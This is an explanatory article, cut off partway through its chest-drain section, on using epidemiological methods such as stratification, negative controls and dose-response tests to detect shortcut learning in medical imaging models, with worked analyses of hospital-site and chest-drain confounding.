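# Epidemiological tests for confounding as detectors of shortcut learning in medical imaging AI

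## Acquisition artefacts, shortcuts and the epidemiologist's tools

A diagnostic imaging model is trained to take an image, such as a chest X-ray, and return a score or an answer about a disease. These models sometimes rely on traces of the scanner, the hospital or a treatment device that happened to accompany the disease in the training images. Machine learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It is not a sign of the disease, so it may not predict the disease at another hospital. Epidemiologists, who study the causes and spread of disease in populations, have dealt with misleading associations for much longer and have standard methods for finding them. Several research groups have applied those methods, or close counterparts, to imaging models.

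### How an image model learns, and how researchers score it

To train an image classifier, developers collect images X with labels Y, such as 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. The model is a function with a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that can be adjusted. A training algorithm feeds in the images and adjusts the parameters to bring the model's scores closer to the labels. The aim is to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually divide the data. They fit the parameters on a training set, monitor progress on a validation set, and keep a test set aside until training is over. In practice, teams reuse the test set over successive rounds of development, which makes its results too optimistic.

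This procedure does not specify how the model should get from image to label. The model computes intermediate quantities, called learned features, most of which have no human description. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two reasons why training often settles on the wrong features: a shortcut can be simpler to learn than the real sign, and less noisy. Both plausibly apply in hospitals, where a scanner leaves much the same texture on every image while early disease is faint and variable. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, constructs an extreme case in which two manufacturers' machines produce plainly different images, and the model can tell diseased from normal in the training set by manufacturer alone. On test data where each manufacturer supplies half of the diseased images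 and half of the normal ones, accuracy drops to 50%, the level expected by chance.

The usual measure of a model's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model for ovarian tumours and 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. That makes 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one without. The model's AUC of 0.91 means that the malignant tumour scored higher in about 91% of these pairs. The AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so dividing every probability by 100 would not change it.

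The definition over pairs also shows how far an artefact alone can carry a model. Suppose a model reads nothing except whether an image came from a portable machine, and scores portable images higher. Let p be the share of diseased patients with a portable image and q the share of healthy ones. The diseased case wins a pair with probability p(1 − q), and the two tie with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Counting ties as half gives

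AUC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2.

With p at 80% and q at 30%, the AUC is 0.75, even though the model uses no anatomical information. A test set from the same hospital has the same p and q, so the AUC there will also be 0.75. External validation, which tests the model on data from institutions that supplied no training data, can expose the problem only if p and q differ there. If an external hospital also sends portable machines to its sickest patients, the shortcut will still work.

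### Traces of how the image was made

An acquisition artefact is anything in an image that comes from how, where or when someone took or processed it, and not from the patient's disease. Some artefacts are plain to see, such as drains, pen marks and text, while others, such as noise, come from the imaging process itself and are easy to miss. The main kinds, and the ways they come to predict disease, are these:

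- Scanners differ in brightness, noise and resolution. If a specialist centre with many sick patients owns one make and a screening clinic owns another, the make predicts the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists both the acquisition site of chest X-rays and the manufacturer of MRI scanners among documented shortcuts.
- The view depends on how ill the patient is. Someone who can stand usually has a chest X-ray with the beam passing from back to front. Someone who cannot leave bed gets a portable machine and a front-to-back image.
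- Side markers are the letters that radiographers place in the frame to show left or right. Departments have their own sets, so the shape or position of a letter can give away the hospital or the ward.
- File compression leaves faint patterns that vary with the export settings of each archive. If the diseased images came from one archive and the healthy ones from another, the patterns separate them.
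- Treatment devices follow diagnosis. Popular chest X-ray datasets contain many images of collapsed lungs from after treatment, with the chest drain in plain view, as *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out.
- Ink on the skin records a doctor's suspicion. Dermatologists draw around lesions that they plan to remove or watch.

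Software can add artefacts after the scan. Skull-stripping removes the skull from a brain scan, leaving only the brain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* found that this step led a neural network to rely more on brain volume. Whether this counts as a shortcut is unclear, because brain shrinkage is a well-established feature of Alzheimer's disease and the processing merely made it the easiest feature to learn.

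*Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) shows that such artefacts are not rare. Researchers labelled 22,012 mammograms by hand and found circular skin markers in 22%, triangular ones in 5%, breast implants in 8%, support devices such as pacemakers in 1%, and spot compression devices, which press on one part of the breast, in 6%. These shares probably overstate the frequency in the full collection of 398,458 images, because the team looked for more positive examples after a first random sample. The dataset's existing tag for spot compression missed many of the images that showed it, which is a problem for any method that relies on hospital records to identify images with artefacts.

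Not every artefact is a shortcut. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of image-based exam questions for current AI models, counts a tube or an implant as a shortcut risk only when it reveals the disease, its stage or its treatment in a way that bypasses the intended reasoning. By this criterion, a pacemaker in a question about a broken wrist would not be a shortcut risk.

### A causal diagram

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. The diagram that fits all the cases has four variables: the disease D, the acquisition A, the image X and the score S. Arrows run to X from D, because fluid or a tumour changes what the detector records, and from A. The only arrow into S comes from X, because the model receives only the image, so acquisition can affect the score only through the pixels.

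Triage or data collection creates the remaining link, between D and A. A hospital may attract sicker patients and also own a particular scanner. Staff may choose the equipment in response to the disease, for example by using a portable machine for a patient who cannot stand. Or the people who assembled the dataset may have taken diseased images from one source and healthy ones from another. All three can produce identical tables of disease against scanner.

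Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, make the general point: for any training dataset one can construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well. Every method for measuring bias therefore needs assumptions from outside the data. Their own diagram splits the image into X_Z, the structures that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that reveal a patient's group, such as sex or age. A dataset is unbiased if, once X_Z is known, X_A adds nothing to the prediction of the label:

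p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A).

If A stands for acquisition, this defines a dataset without shortcuts. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can identify the pixels that make up X_Z, and recovering X_Z from data requires strong assumptions.

The label also needs a place in the diagram. Castro and colleagues distinguish between models that predict a cause from its effect (the "anticausal" direction) and models that predict an effect from its cause. The test is whether the label would have been different if the image had been digitally edited. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would not change. The biopsy stands in for the cancer, which shaped the image, so the model predicts a cause from its effect. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" after looking at the picture could well change, so in that case the image causes the label.

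The source of the labels matters for shortcut learning. When a radiologist's reading supplies the label, blur in a portable X-ray can affect both the image the model sees and the label it learns to reproduce. Labels taken from radiology reports may not depend on the image alone, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. Most researchers who use MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays from one US hospital, rely on labels that software extracted from such reports. Castro and colleagues advise consulting records of how people collected and labelled the data before drawing the causal diagram.

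### Confounding, selection bias and the basic tools

Influenza vaccination in older people illustrates the epidemiological ideas without any AI. Suppose healthier people are more likely to get the vaccine and less likely to end up in hospital. Health is then a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other, so the vaccine would look protective even if it had no effect.

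Selection bias occurs when the way people enter a dataset creates or distorts an association. For example, a study might enrol only people who came to a clinic for a flu test. Some came because they were very ill, and others because they are careful about their health, which also makes them more likely to be vaccinated. Among people at the clinic, those who are unvaccinated are more likely to be there because of serious illness, so the vaccine looks protective again, even if vaccination and flu are unrelated in the town as a whole. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

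Castro and colleagues extend the analysis of selection bias to images. They note that selecting on the diagnosis alone, for example by collecting extra cancer cases, only changes how common the disease is in the data. Selection creates a false association between image and label when it depends on both, or on causes of both, as when the extra cancer cases come from a different hospital.

Stratification measures an association separately within groups that share the same value of a suspected confounder, for example by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people who are equally frail. Matching applies the same idea when subjects are chosen, for example by pairing each hospital patient with someone outside hospital of similar age and health. Both methods work only for measured confounders, and each group must contain both exposed and unexposed people, a requirement called positivity. Matching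 can also introduce bias if the matching variable lies on the causal path from exposure to disease, according to *COSMOS-E*, a guidance paper on reviews of observational studies.

A negative control looks for an association where no causal effect can exist. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of older people in which flu vaccination had virtually the same association with hospital admission before the flu season as during it. The vaccine cannot prevent flu that is not circulating, so this suggests that underlying health explains the association. Admission before the season is a negative control outcome. Epidemiologists also use negative control exposures, which cannot affect the outcome of interest. The imaging counterpart is an input with the evidence of disease removed, and a sound model should fail on it. *Negative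 controls and how to use them* notes that a control is informative only if it is subject to the same confounding as the association under study.

### From exposures to pixels

Epidemiologists study whether an exposure, such as a vaccine, affects an outcome in people. A diagnostic model is a fixed function from pixels to a score, and the question is whether that function depends on an artefact. This is easier to test in one respect, because investigators can run the function on any image as often as necessary, including images altered on purpose, whereas nobody can repeat a winter with the vaccine withheld. But a learned feature, unlike vaccination, usually has no name and no recorded values. It may blend scanner noise with body position in a way that no hospital ever recorded, in which case investigators cannot stratify on it.

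Which variable is the confounder depends on the question. If a high AUC might reflect acquisition, then acquisition is the suspected confounder, and the natural check is to compute the AUC within one scanner type or one view. If an artefact might change the score, the disease is the confounder, because sick patients rightly score higher and also have the artefact more often. The check is then to compare scores among healthy patients with and without the artefact.

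Splitting the data by group is easy and often revealing. In an example from Kooi, a model detects every diseased case on manufacturer A's images and half of them on manufacturer B's. If A supplies 90% of the test cases, overall sensitivity (the share of diseased cases detected) is 95%. At a clinic with the opposite mix, it would be 55%. The difference between manufacturers does not prove a shortcut, since B's images could be worse or B's patients could have smaller lesions.

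*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that machine learning papers use "confounder", "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" almost interchangeably. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) draw a graph in which a confounder causes both the diagnosis and a second image property, but they also call the second property a "confounder". To an epidemiologist, the hospital is the confounder, and the scanner's texture in the image is an effect of it.

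### Is the dataset confounded, does the model hold the information, does it use it?

Researchers often merge these three questions, although each calls for different evidence.

Researchers can check whether a dataset is confounded without using a model. They tabulate disease against artefact, look for an association, and ask how it arose. Müller and Berens found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strong the confounding was in the training data, so the table is a good warning, although it cannot show what a particular model learned.

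To find out whether a model holds the artefact information, researchers usually train a second, small classifier on its internal features and see whether it can predict the artefact. What a model can hold depends on what the image reveals, and that varies a great deal. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise patient groups and got AUCs from 0.642, for sex in one set of retinal photographs, to 0.986, for sex in chest X-rays. They explain why this matters with the identity

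p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) p(a | x),

where a is the group. Put the scanner in the place of a. If the image gives the scanner away, p(a | x) is close to 0 or 1 and the model can apply a separate rule to each machine. If it does not, p(a | x) is just the overall share of each scanner, and every image gets the same weighted mixture of rules. In their experiments they relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. Where the group was hard to recognise (AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly. Where it was easier, accuracy for that group got worse.

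A model uses the information it encodes only if that information changes its output. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish such use. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) had made an earlier attempt in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They trained many versions of a model with more or less information about age in their features, and checked whether unequal performance across ages rose and fell with the amount of that information.

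Their acne classifier illustrates the difference between the three questions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so disease and age were strongly associated in the data. Age predictions from the model's features were off by 9.6 years on average, compared with 13.3 for uninformed guessing, so the model encoded information about age. Yet changing the amount of age information it encoded did not significantly change the unfairness (p = 0.07). This is not evidence of a shortcut, but it only weakly supports the claim that age had no effect.

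The same team's chest X-ray models provide stronger evidence. Among models whose features revealed age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data. The amount of age information in the features therefore barely predicted its effect on performance.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found a similar gap in MIMIC-CXR. They removed the part of a model's features that a patient characteristic predicts linearly, retrained a simple classifier on the rest, and measured the loss of AUC. Sex could be predicted from the original features with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's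 AUC by 0.018. A nonlinear classifier could still recover sex from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.97, so the result applies only to linear use. Heart failure also has real effects on a chest X-ray, so the larger loss need not mean the model used a shortcut.

Some tools still treat a model that encodes information about an attribute as if it used that information. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software package by Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), defines shortcut detection as finding information about an attribute in the features beyond what the label explains. By that definition, a model has a shortcut even if it ignores the information. The package combines many detectors, and in its developers' own tests, three of them falsely detected a shortcut every time on synthetic data that contained none.

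Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most current machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. The Clever Hans effect is an older nickname for the problem, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was in fact reading the questioner's face. The reviewers went through 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail, sorting them into methods for detecting shortcuts and methods for reducing them. The 37 were selected for close reading, so 37 out of 173 is not an estimate of how often researchers test for shortcuts.

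## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital: stratification by site

Stratification requires a record of which group each image came from. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three US hospital systems, with a record of which hospital each came from, and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. Their models are now several generations old, but the published figures are detailed enough to work out how much of a high AUC came from recognising the hospital rather than from findings in the lungs.

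### Three hospital systems

The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University network 3,807. The share with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

This gap arose partly because the hospitals imaged different patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The hospitals also labelled images differently. Software extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiology reports and counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. The hospital therefore influenced the label through its patients and its labelling standard, and it influenced the image through its equipment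 and processing, which makes it a confounder of image and label.

The team trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept each patient's images together, so nobody appeared in both training and test data, and they held back all of Indiana for external validation. The AUCs were:

| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
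|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the jointly trained model scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 on its two halves. That can happen only if patients from different hospitals are much easier to rank against each other than patients from the same hospital.

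A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). The metal side markers that technicians place in the corner of the frame were especially informative, but hiding them would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions each indicated the NIH with at least 95% certainty. These regions are not fully independent, because a deep network mixes in information from neighbouring parts of the image, but the information identifying the hospital was clearly not confined to one corner.

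After outside reviewers commented on the study, Zech and colleagues added a baseline that ranked every patient by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, without using the X-ray. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861, higher than the AUC of any trained model within a single hospital.

### Splitting the pooled AUC

Because the AUC averages over pairs of a diseased and a healthy case, it can be split according to where the two cases come from. Let p_g be the share of diseased cases that come from hospital g, q_h the share of healthy cases that come from hospital h, and A_gh the probability that a diseased case from g scores higher than a healthy case from h. Then

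AUC = Σ_g Σ_h p_g q_h A_gh.

The terms with g = h contain the within-hospital AUCs that stratification by site produces. The other terms compare one hospital with another.

Applying the overall prevalences to the test set gives about 2,869 positive and 5,519 negative images at Mount Sinai (8,388 in all), and about 265 positive and 21,797 negative images at the NIH (22,062 in all). Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.6% of the diseased cases but only 20.2% of the healthy ones. Multiplying the shares gives four kinds of pair:

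| Diseased case from | Healthy case from | Share of all pairs | AUC if ranked by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.5 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 |

Ranking by hospital alone orders every pair in the top row correctly, ties the pairs within each hospital and orders every pair in the bottom row incorrectly. Its AUC is 0.731 + 0.5 × (0.185 + 0.067) = 0.857. The published value is slightly higher, at 0.861, because the Mount Sinai test set had a larger share of positive images than the hospital's full collection. The reported sensitivity, specificity and accuracy imply a share of about 36%, compared with 34.2% in the full collection. Using 36% gives an AUC of 0.860.

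The same shares account for the AUC of 0.931. The within-hospital pairs contribute 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733 = 0.198. If the model always scored Mount Sinai's diseased patients above the NIH's healthy ones and got every pair in the bottom row wrong, the total would be 0.198 + 0.731 = 0.929, or 0.931 with the corrected prevalence. The model averaged 0.79 on pairs within a hospital, so the published AUC implies an average of about 0.98 on pairs between hospitals.

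A model can score highly on pairs between hospitals without using a shortcut. A Mount Sinai inpatient with pneumonia may be visibly much sicker than a healthy outpatient at the NIH, and a sound model could then easily rank the pair correctly. A model trained only on NIH images could not have learned that Mount Sinai images are more often positive, yet by the same calculation it averaged 0.79 on these pairs. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images averaged 0.89, perhaps because NIH images resemble those of Mount Sinai's healthier patients. Training on both raised the average to 0.98, but the AUC within Mount Sinai rose only from 0.802 to 0.805, and the AUC within the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.733. On these tests, adding a second hospital to the training data improved almost nothing except the model's ability to rank one hospital's images above the other's.

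The joint model may have been no worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana, the external site, than in the hospitals it was trained on. Zech and colleagues emphasise that its AUC fell from 0.931 on pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana, but 0.815 is slightly above its AUC within either training hospital, and above what the single-hospital models achieved in Indiana (0.725 and 0.756). The pooled figure was a poor measure of the model's ability to recognise pneumonia, and the stratified figures would have been a better guide to performance elsewhere. The comparison is imprecise, since Indiana had only 39 positive images and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. External validation can also mislead, as it did for the COVID-19 models discussed later.

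Taking the hospital into account, as the joint model did, is correct if the aim is to estimate probabilities across these two hospitals, because an image from Mount Sinai really was more likely to have a pneumonia label. But it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide whose X-ray to read first. Adding the same amount to every score there leaves the order of her patients unchanged, so the relevant figure for that purpose is 0.805.

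Stratification worked here because the hospital was recorded for each image and positivity held, meaning that every hospital had images both with and without pneumonia. Positivity held only narrowly at the NIH, where about 265 of 22,062 images were positive and the AUC had a confidence interval of 0.703 to 0.762.

### Varying the strength of the confounding

If the model exploits the link between hospital and pneumonia, strengthening that link in the training data should increase the effect. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response relationship. To test for one, Zech and colleagues sampled five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and trained a model on each. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% and equal for men and women, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

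In the table below, the values in the column for the hospital alone come from the formula in the previous section, 0.5 + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the shares of diseased and healthy patients who come from the high-prevalence hospital. The calculation assumes that the internal test set had the same prevalences as the cohort.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
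|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the imbalance in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals grows, internal AUC rises and external AUC falls, whichever hospital has more cases. The two AUCs are practically equal when prevalence is balanced (p = 0.88) and differ by 0.258 in the most extreme cohort. The size of the imbalance matters more than its direction, as expected if the model can learn either hospital as a sign of pneumonia. Internal AUC is still somewhat higher when Mount Sinai has the higher prevalence, probably because pneumonia was easier to detect there, as the higher within-hospital AUC at Mount Sinai in the main experiment suggests.

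This is stronger evidence than the split of the pooled AUC, because the team changed the suspected cause and measured the result. The rise in internal AUC is well measured. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the most extreme cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. Balancing pneumonia between the hospitals also doesn't remove other differences within each hospital, so the model trained on the balanced cohort may have used other shortcuts.

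*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) later added a harder test, in which the association seen in training was reversed at test time. The study used chest X-rays from Stanford, with fluid around the lungs as the disease and the patient's sex in place of the hospital. The researchers selected training images so that 95% of diseased patients were of one sex and 95% of healthy patients were of the other. The model's AUC was 0.985 on new images with the same association, 0.805 with no association and 0.458 with the association reversed. The last figure is worse than chance, which is hard to explain unless the model was relying on sex. Oversampling the rare combinations during training raised AUC to 0.900 with no association and 0.798 with it reversed, but the model still did worse when the association was reversed.

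### Departments inside one hospital

Stratifying by hospital treats each hospital as uniform, but Mount Sinai's X-rays and pneumonia rates differed by department. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a portable Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It classified all 5,805 inpatient and all 449 emergency test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

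The team found the reason only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white inverted and with distinctive text for the side of the body and the portable scanner. Nobody had thought to stratify by any of these differences beforehand. The within-hospital AUC of 0.805 may therefore partly reflect comparisons between departments, just as the 0.931 partly reflected comparisons between hospitals.

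The contribution is probably tiny for these two departments. About 93% of the portable images with a recorded department came from the wards, so nearly all pairs are ward against ward, and ranking by department alone would give an AUC of only 0.51. The contrast between these portable images and the rest of Mount Sinai's collection is larger. The published counts and percentages imply that these images include about 12,600 of the hospital's 14,515 positives, which leaves a prevalence of about 17% among the other 11,320 images. Ranking on this distinction alone would give an AUC of about 0.60.

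It is unclear how much the pneumonia model used information about the department. A different network recognised the departments, so its success shows only that the images contain this information. Zech and colleagues did not report the pneumonia model's AUC within each department. A portable scan is also partly a sign of severe illness. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on this sign might generalise well but be of little use to a doctor, who can already see that the patient is in bed.

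A good AUC within a stratum rules out the stratifying variable as the explanation for that AUC, but not other variables that differ within the stratum. Investigators can keep splitting by department, then machine, then view, but each split leaves fewer cases per stratum, and eventually positivity fails. They also can't split on variables that nobody recorded, which is the problem with the chest drains discussed in the next section.

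Hospitals record clinical context in their notes, which allows finer stratification. Wang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used discharge summaries written before each X-ray to estimate the prior probability of each finding. Models performed worse among patients with a high prior probability of the finding. Performance also dropped after matching or reweighting removed the link between prior context and the label. These results could mean that the models rely partly on signs of how ill the patient is in general. But Wang concludes that high-risk patients are also harder to classify from the image, and a lower AUC in a stratum could have either cause.

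### Do current models still recognise the site?

Zech's networks were trained end to end on one set of diagnoses. Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large network trained once on a huge image collection, and fit a small classifier to the features it produces. If those features identify the hospital, every classifier built on them can use that information.

Public chest X-ray collections, which are often used to train such models, remain easy to tell apart. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) trained conventional networks to identify which of four large collections, three American and one Spanish, an image came from. The study took 100,000 images from each, standardised their file format, compression and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear. The best network still scored about 99%, against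 25% for guessing. It did about as well on images reduced to the heart and lungs, and scored 89% on bare outlines of the organs. Outlines contain no scanner texture, so some of the signal must come from the patients, how staff positioned them, or the software that drew the outlines.

Foundation models for chest X-rays retain part of this information. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, fitted linear classifiers to the features of 18 public models, including some developed for other kinds of image. On 20,000 X-rays from three US health systems, these classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. They identified the institution from 37 options with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the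 most common one. The institution result is not comparable with the 99.9% of 2018, because there were many more institutions to choose from and a linear classifier on fixed features is a weaker detector than a whole network trained for the job.

It is less clear how much this reduces performance on chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues described each image only by its similarity to a set of reference images and fitted classifiers to data from Boston. AUC fell by 0.077 on Stanford's images and 0.040 on the NIH's, but did not change significantly on one Spanish and one Vietnamese collection. Differences in labels or patients could explain the losses just as well as a site signature. For CT, *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that searches for similar scans performed near chance with every model tested. It suggests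 that scanner and protocol can affect which scans look alike more than the disease does, but did not test this separately.

The evidence is much better in pathology, where models read digital images of stained tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently, so their images differ. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten foundation models on tissue from five cancer types and five centres. A simple classifier using features from the Phikon-v2 model identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

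They also tested whether the centre affected errors. They used a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the feature space, and for every mistake they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They restricted this check to breast and colon cancer, the two types for which all five centres had supplied images, which satisfies the positivity requirement. If the centre were irrelevant, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified image. The share was above a fifth for all ten models, and for Phikon-v2 it was above 95% among the closest neighbours. This is evidence that classifiers of this type, at least, use the centre information that the models encode.

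In 2026, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build the PathoROB benchmark, reported a larger comparison in which all 20 pathology foundation models revealed the hospital of origin, with accuracies from 88% to 98%. In one example, a classifier confidently classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data. Corrections applied after training substantially reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

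PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, also uses nearest neighbours. It counts neighbours of the same tissue class from a different hospital (SO) and neighbours of a different class from the same hospital (OS), then computes SO / (SO + OS). A value of 1 means that only biology determines which images are close together, and 0 means that only the hospital does. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of 0.02 for Phikon-v2 on lymph node tissue from five Dutch centres, so about 98% of the neighbours counted were of a different class from the same hospital. When the researchers clustered the features automatically, the clusters corresponded to the medical centre and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer.

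Further training can remove much of the signature. Using a training method they did not publish, Filiot and colleagues raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's index on the Dutch tissue to 0.70. Accuracy on other tasks rose modestly, with the average over 63 slide-level tasks going from 54.9 to 56.6 points. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method that amounts to matching. It pairs images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners, so that almost nothing but the acquisition differs within a pair, and trains the model to give matching locations similar features. The robustness index improved for all seven models tested, to between 0.84 and 0.91. The developers used that index to choose which version of each model to keep, which inflates the result. But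 the models also became better at finding the same tissue under scanners excluded from training, and average AUC over 38 cancer classification tasks rose for every model.

These gains give a rough estimate of how the site signature affects accuracy. Removing much of it usually improves accuracy and otherwise reduces it only slightly. The estimate does not completely isolate the signature's effect, since extra training may improve a model in other ways. For several of the seven models, the predicted probabilities also became less well calibrated. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that even without such treatment, twelve pathology foundation models withstood realistic image changes better than older networks did, although making the models larger brought diminishing returns.

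## Pneumothorax detectors and chest drains: strata that no one recorded

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors may just watch a small one, but they often insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays. If an X-ray shows a drain, someone has usually already found and treated the pneumothorax, so a detector could help most with patients who don't have one. Zech and colleagues could stratify by hospital because their data recorded it, but the NIH chest X-rays came with no record of drains.

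Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a public reproduction of CheXNet, a network that looks for 14 conditions in the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test set for drains and measured an AUC of 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. They found that 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The model did worst on untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal, whereas treated pneumothorax is usually benign.

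### A consequence of the disease

In the pneumonia study the hospital was a confounder, but a chest drain is a consequence of the disease. Doctors insert it to treat the pneumothorax, and it then appears in the image. A model can use the drain to predict pneumothorax because patients with drains have the condition more often. But the drain goes in after the diagnosis, so it is missing when a doctor still has to make one.

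Unlike a confounder, a chest drain is a consequence of pneumothorax, so stratifying on it removes part of a real association (the part that runs through treatment) rather than a misleading one. This is the right part to remove when judging a detector, because the AUC among patients without drains estimates how well the model would do before treatment. It does not estimate how much a drain changes the model's score.

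Splitting by drain also changes which patients enter each comparison. Someone with a pneumothorax and no drain may be a new case, a missed one, or one that doctors chose to watch. Someone with a drain and no visible pneumothorax may have a re-expanded lung, or may have needed the drain to remove fluid. So among patients with drains, those without a pneumothorax are more likely to have fluid, and a model could use the fluid to separate the two groups. This is the same kind of selection bias as in the flu clinic example.

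Pneumothorax size is a simpler problem. If doctors drain large pneumothoraces and watch small ones, untreated cases will be harder to see, so even a model that ignores drains will have a lower AUC on images without them.

### One pool of controls

Several of the drain studies split only the pneumothorax cases and compare both halves with the same controls, meaning images without a pneumothorax. In the notation of the previous section, with D for drain and N for no drain, A_DN is the probability that a case with a drain scores higher than a control without one. If q is the share of controls with a drain, the two AUCs are

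with drains: q A_DD + (1 − q) A_DN

without drains: q A_ND + (1 − q) A_NN.

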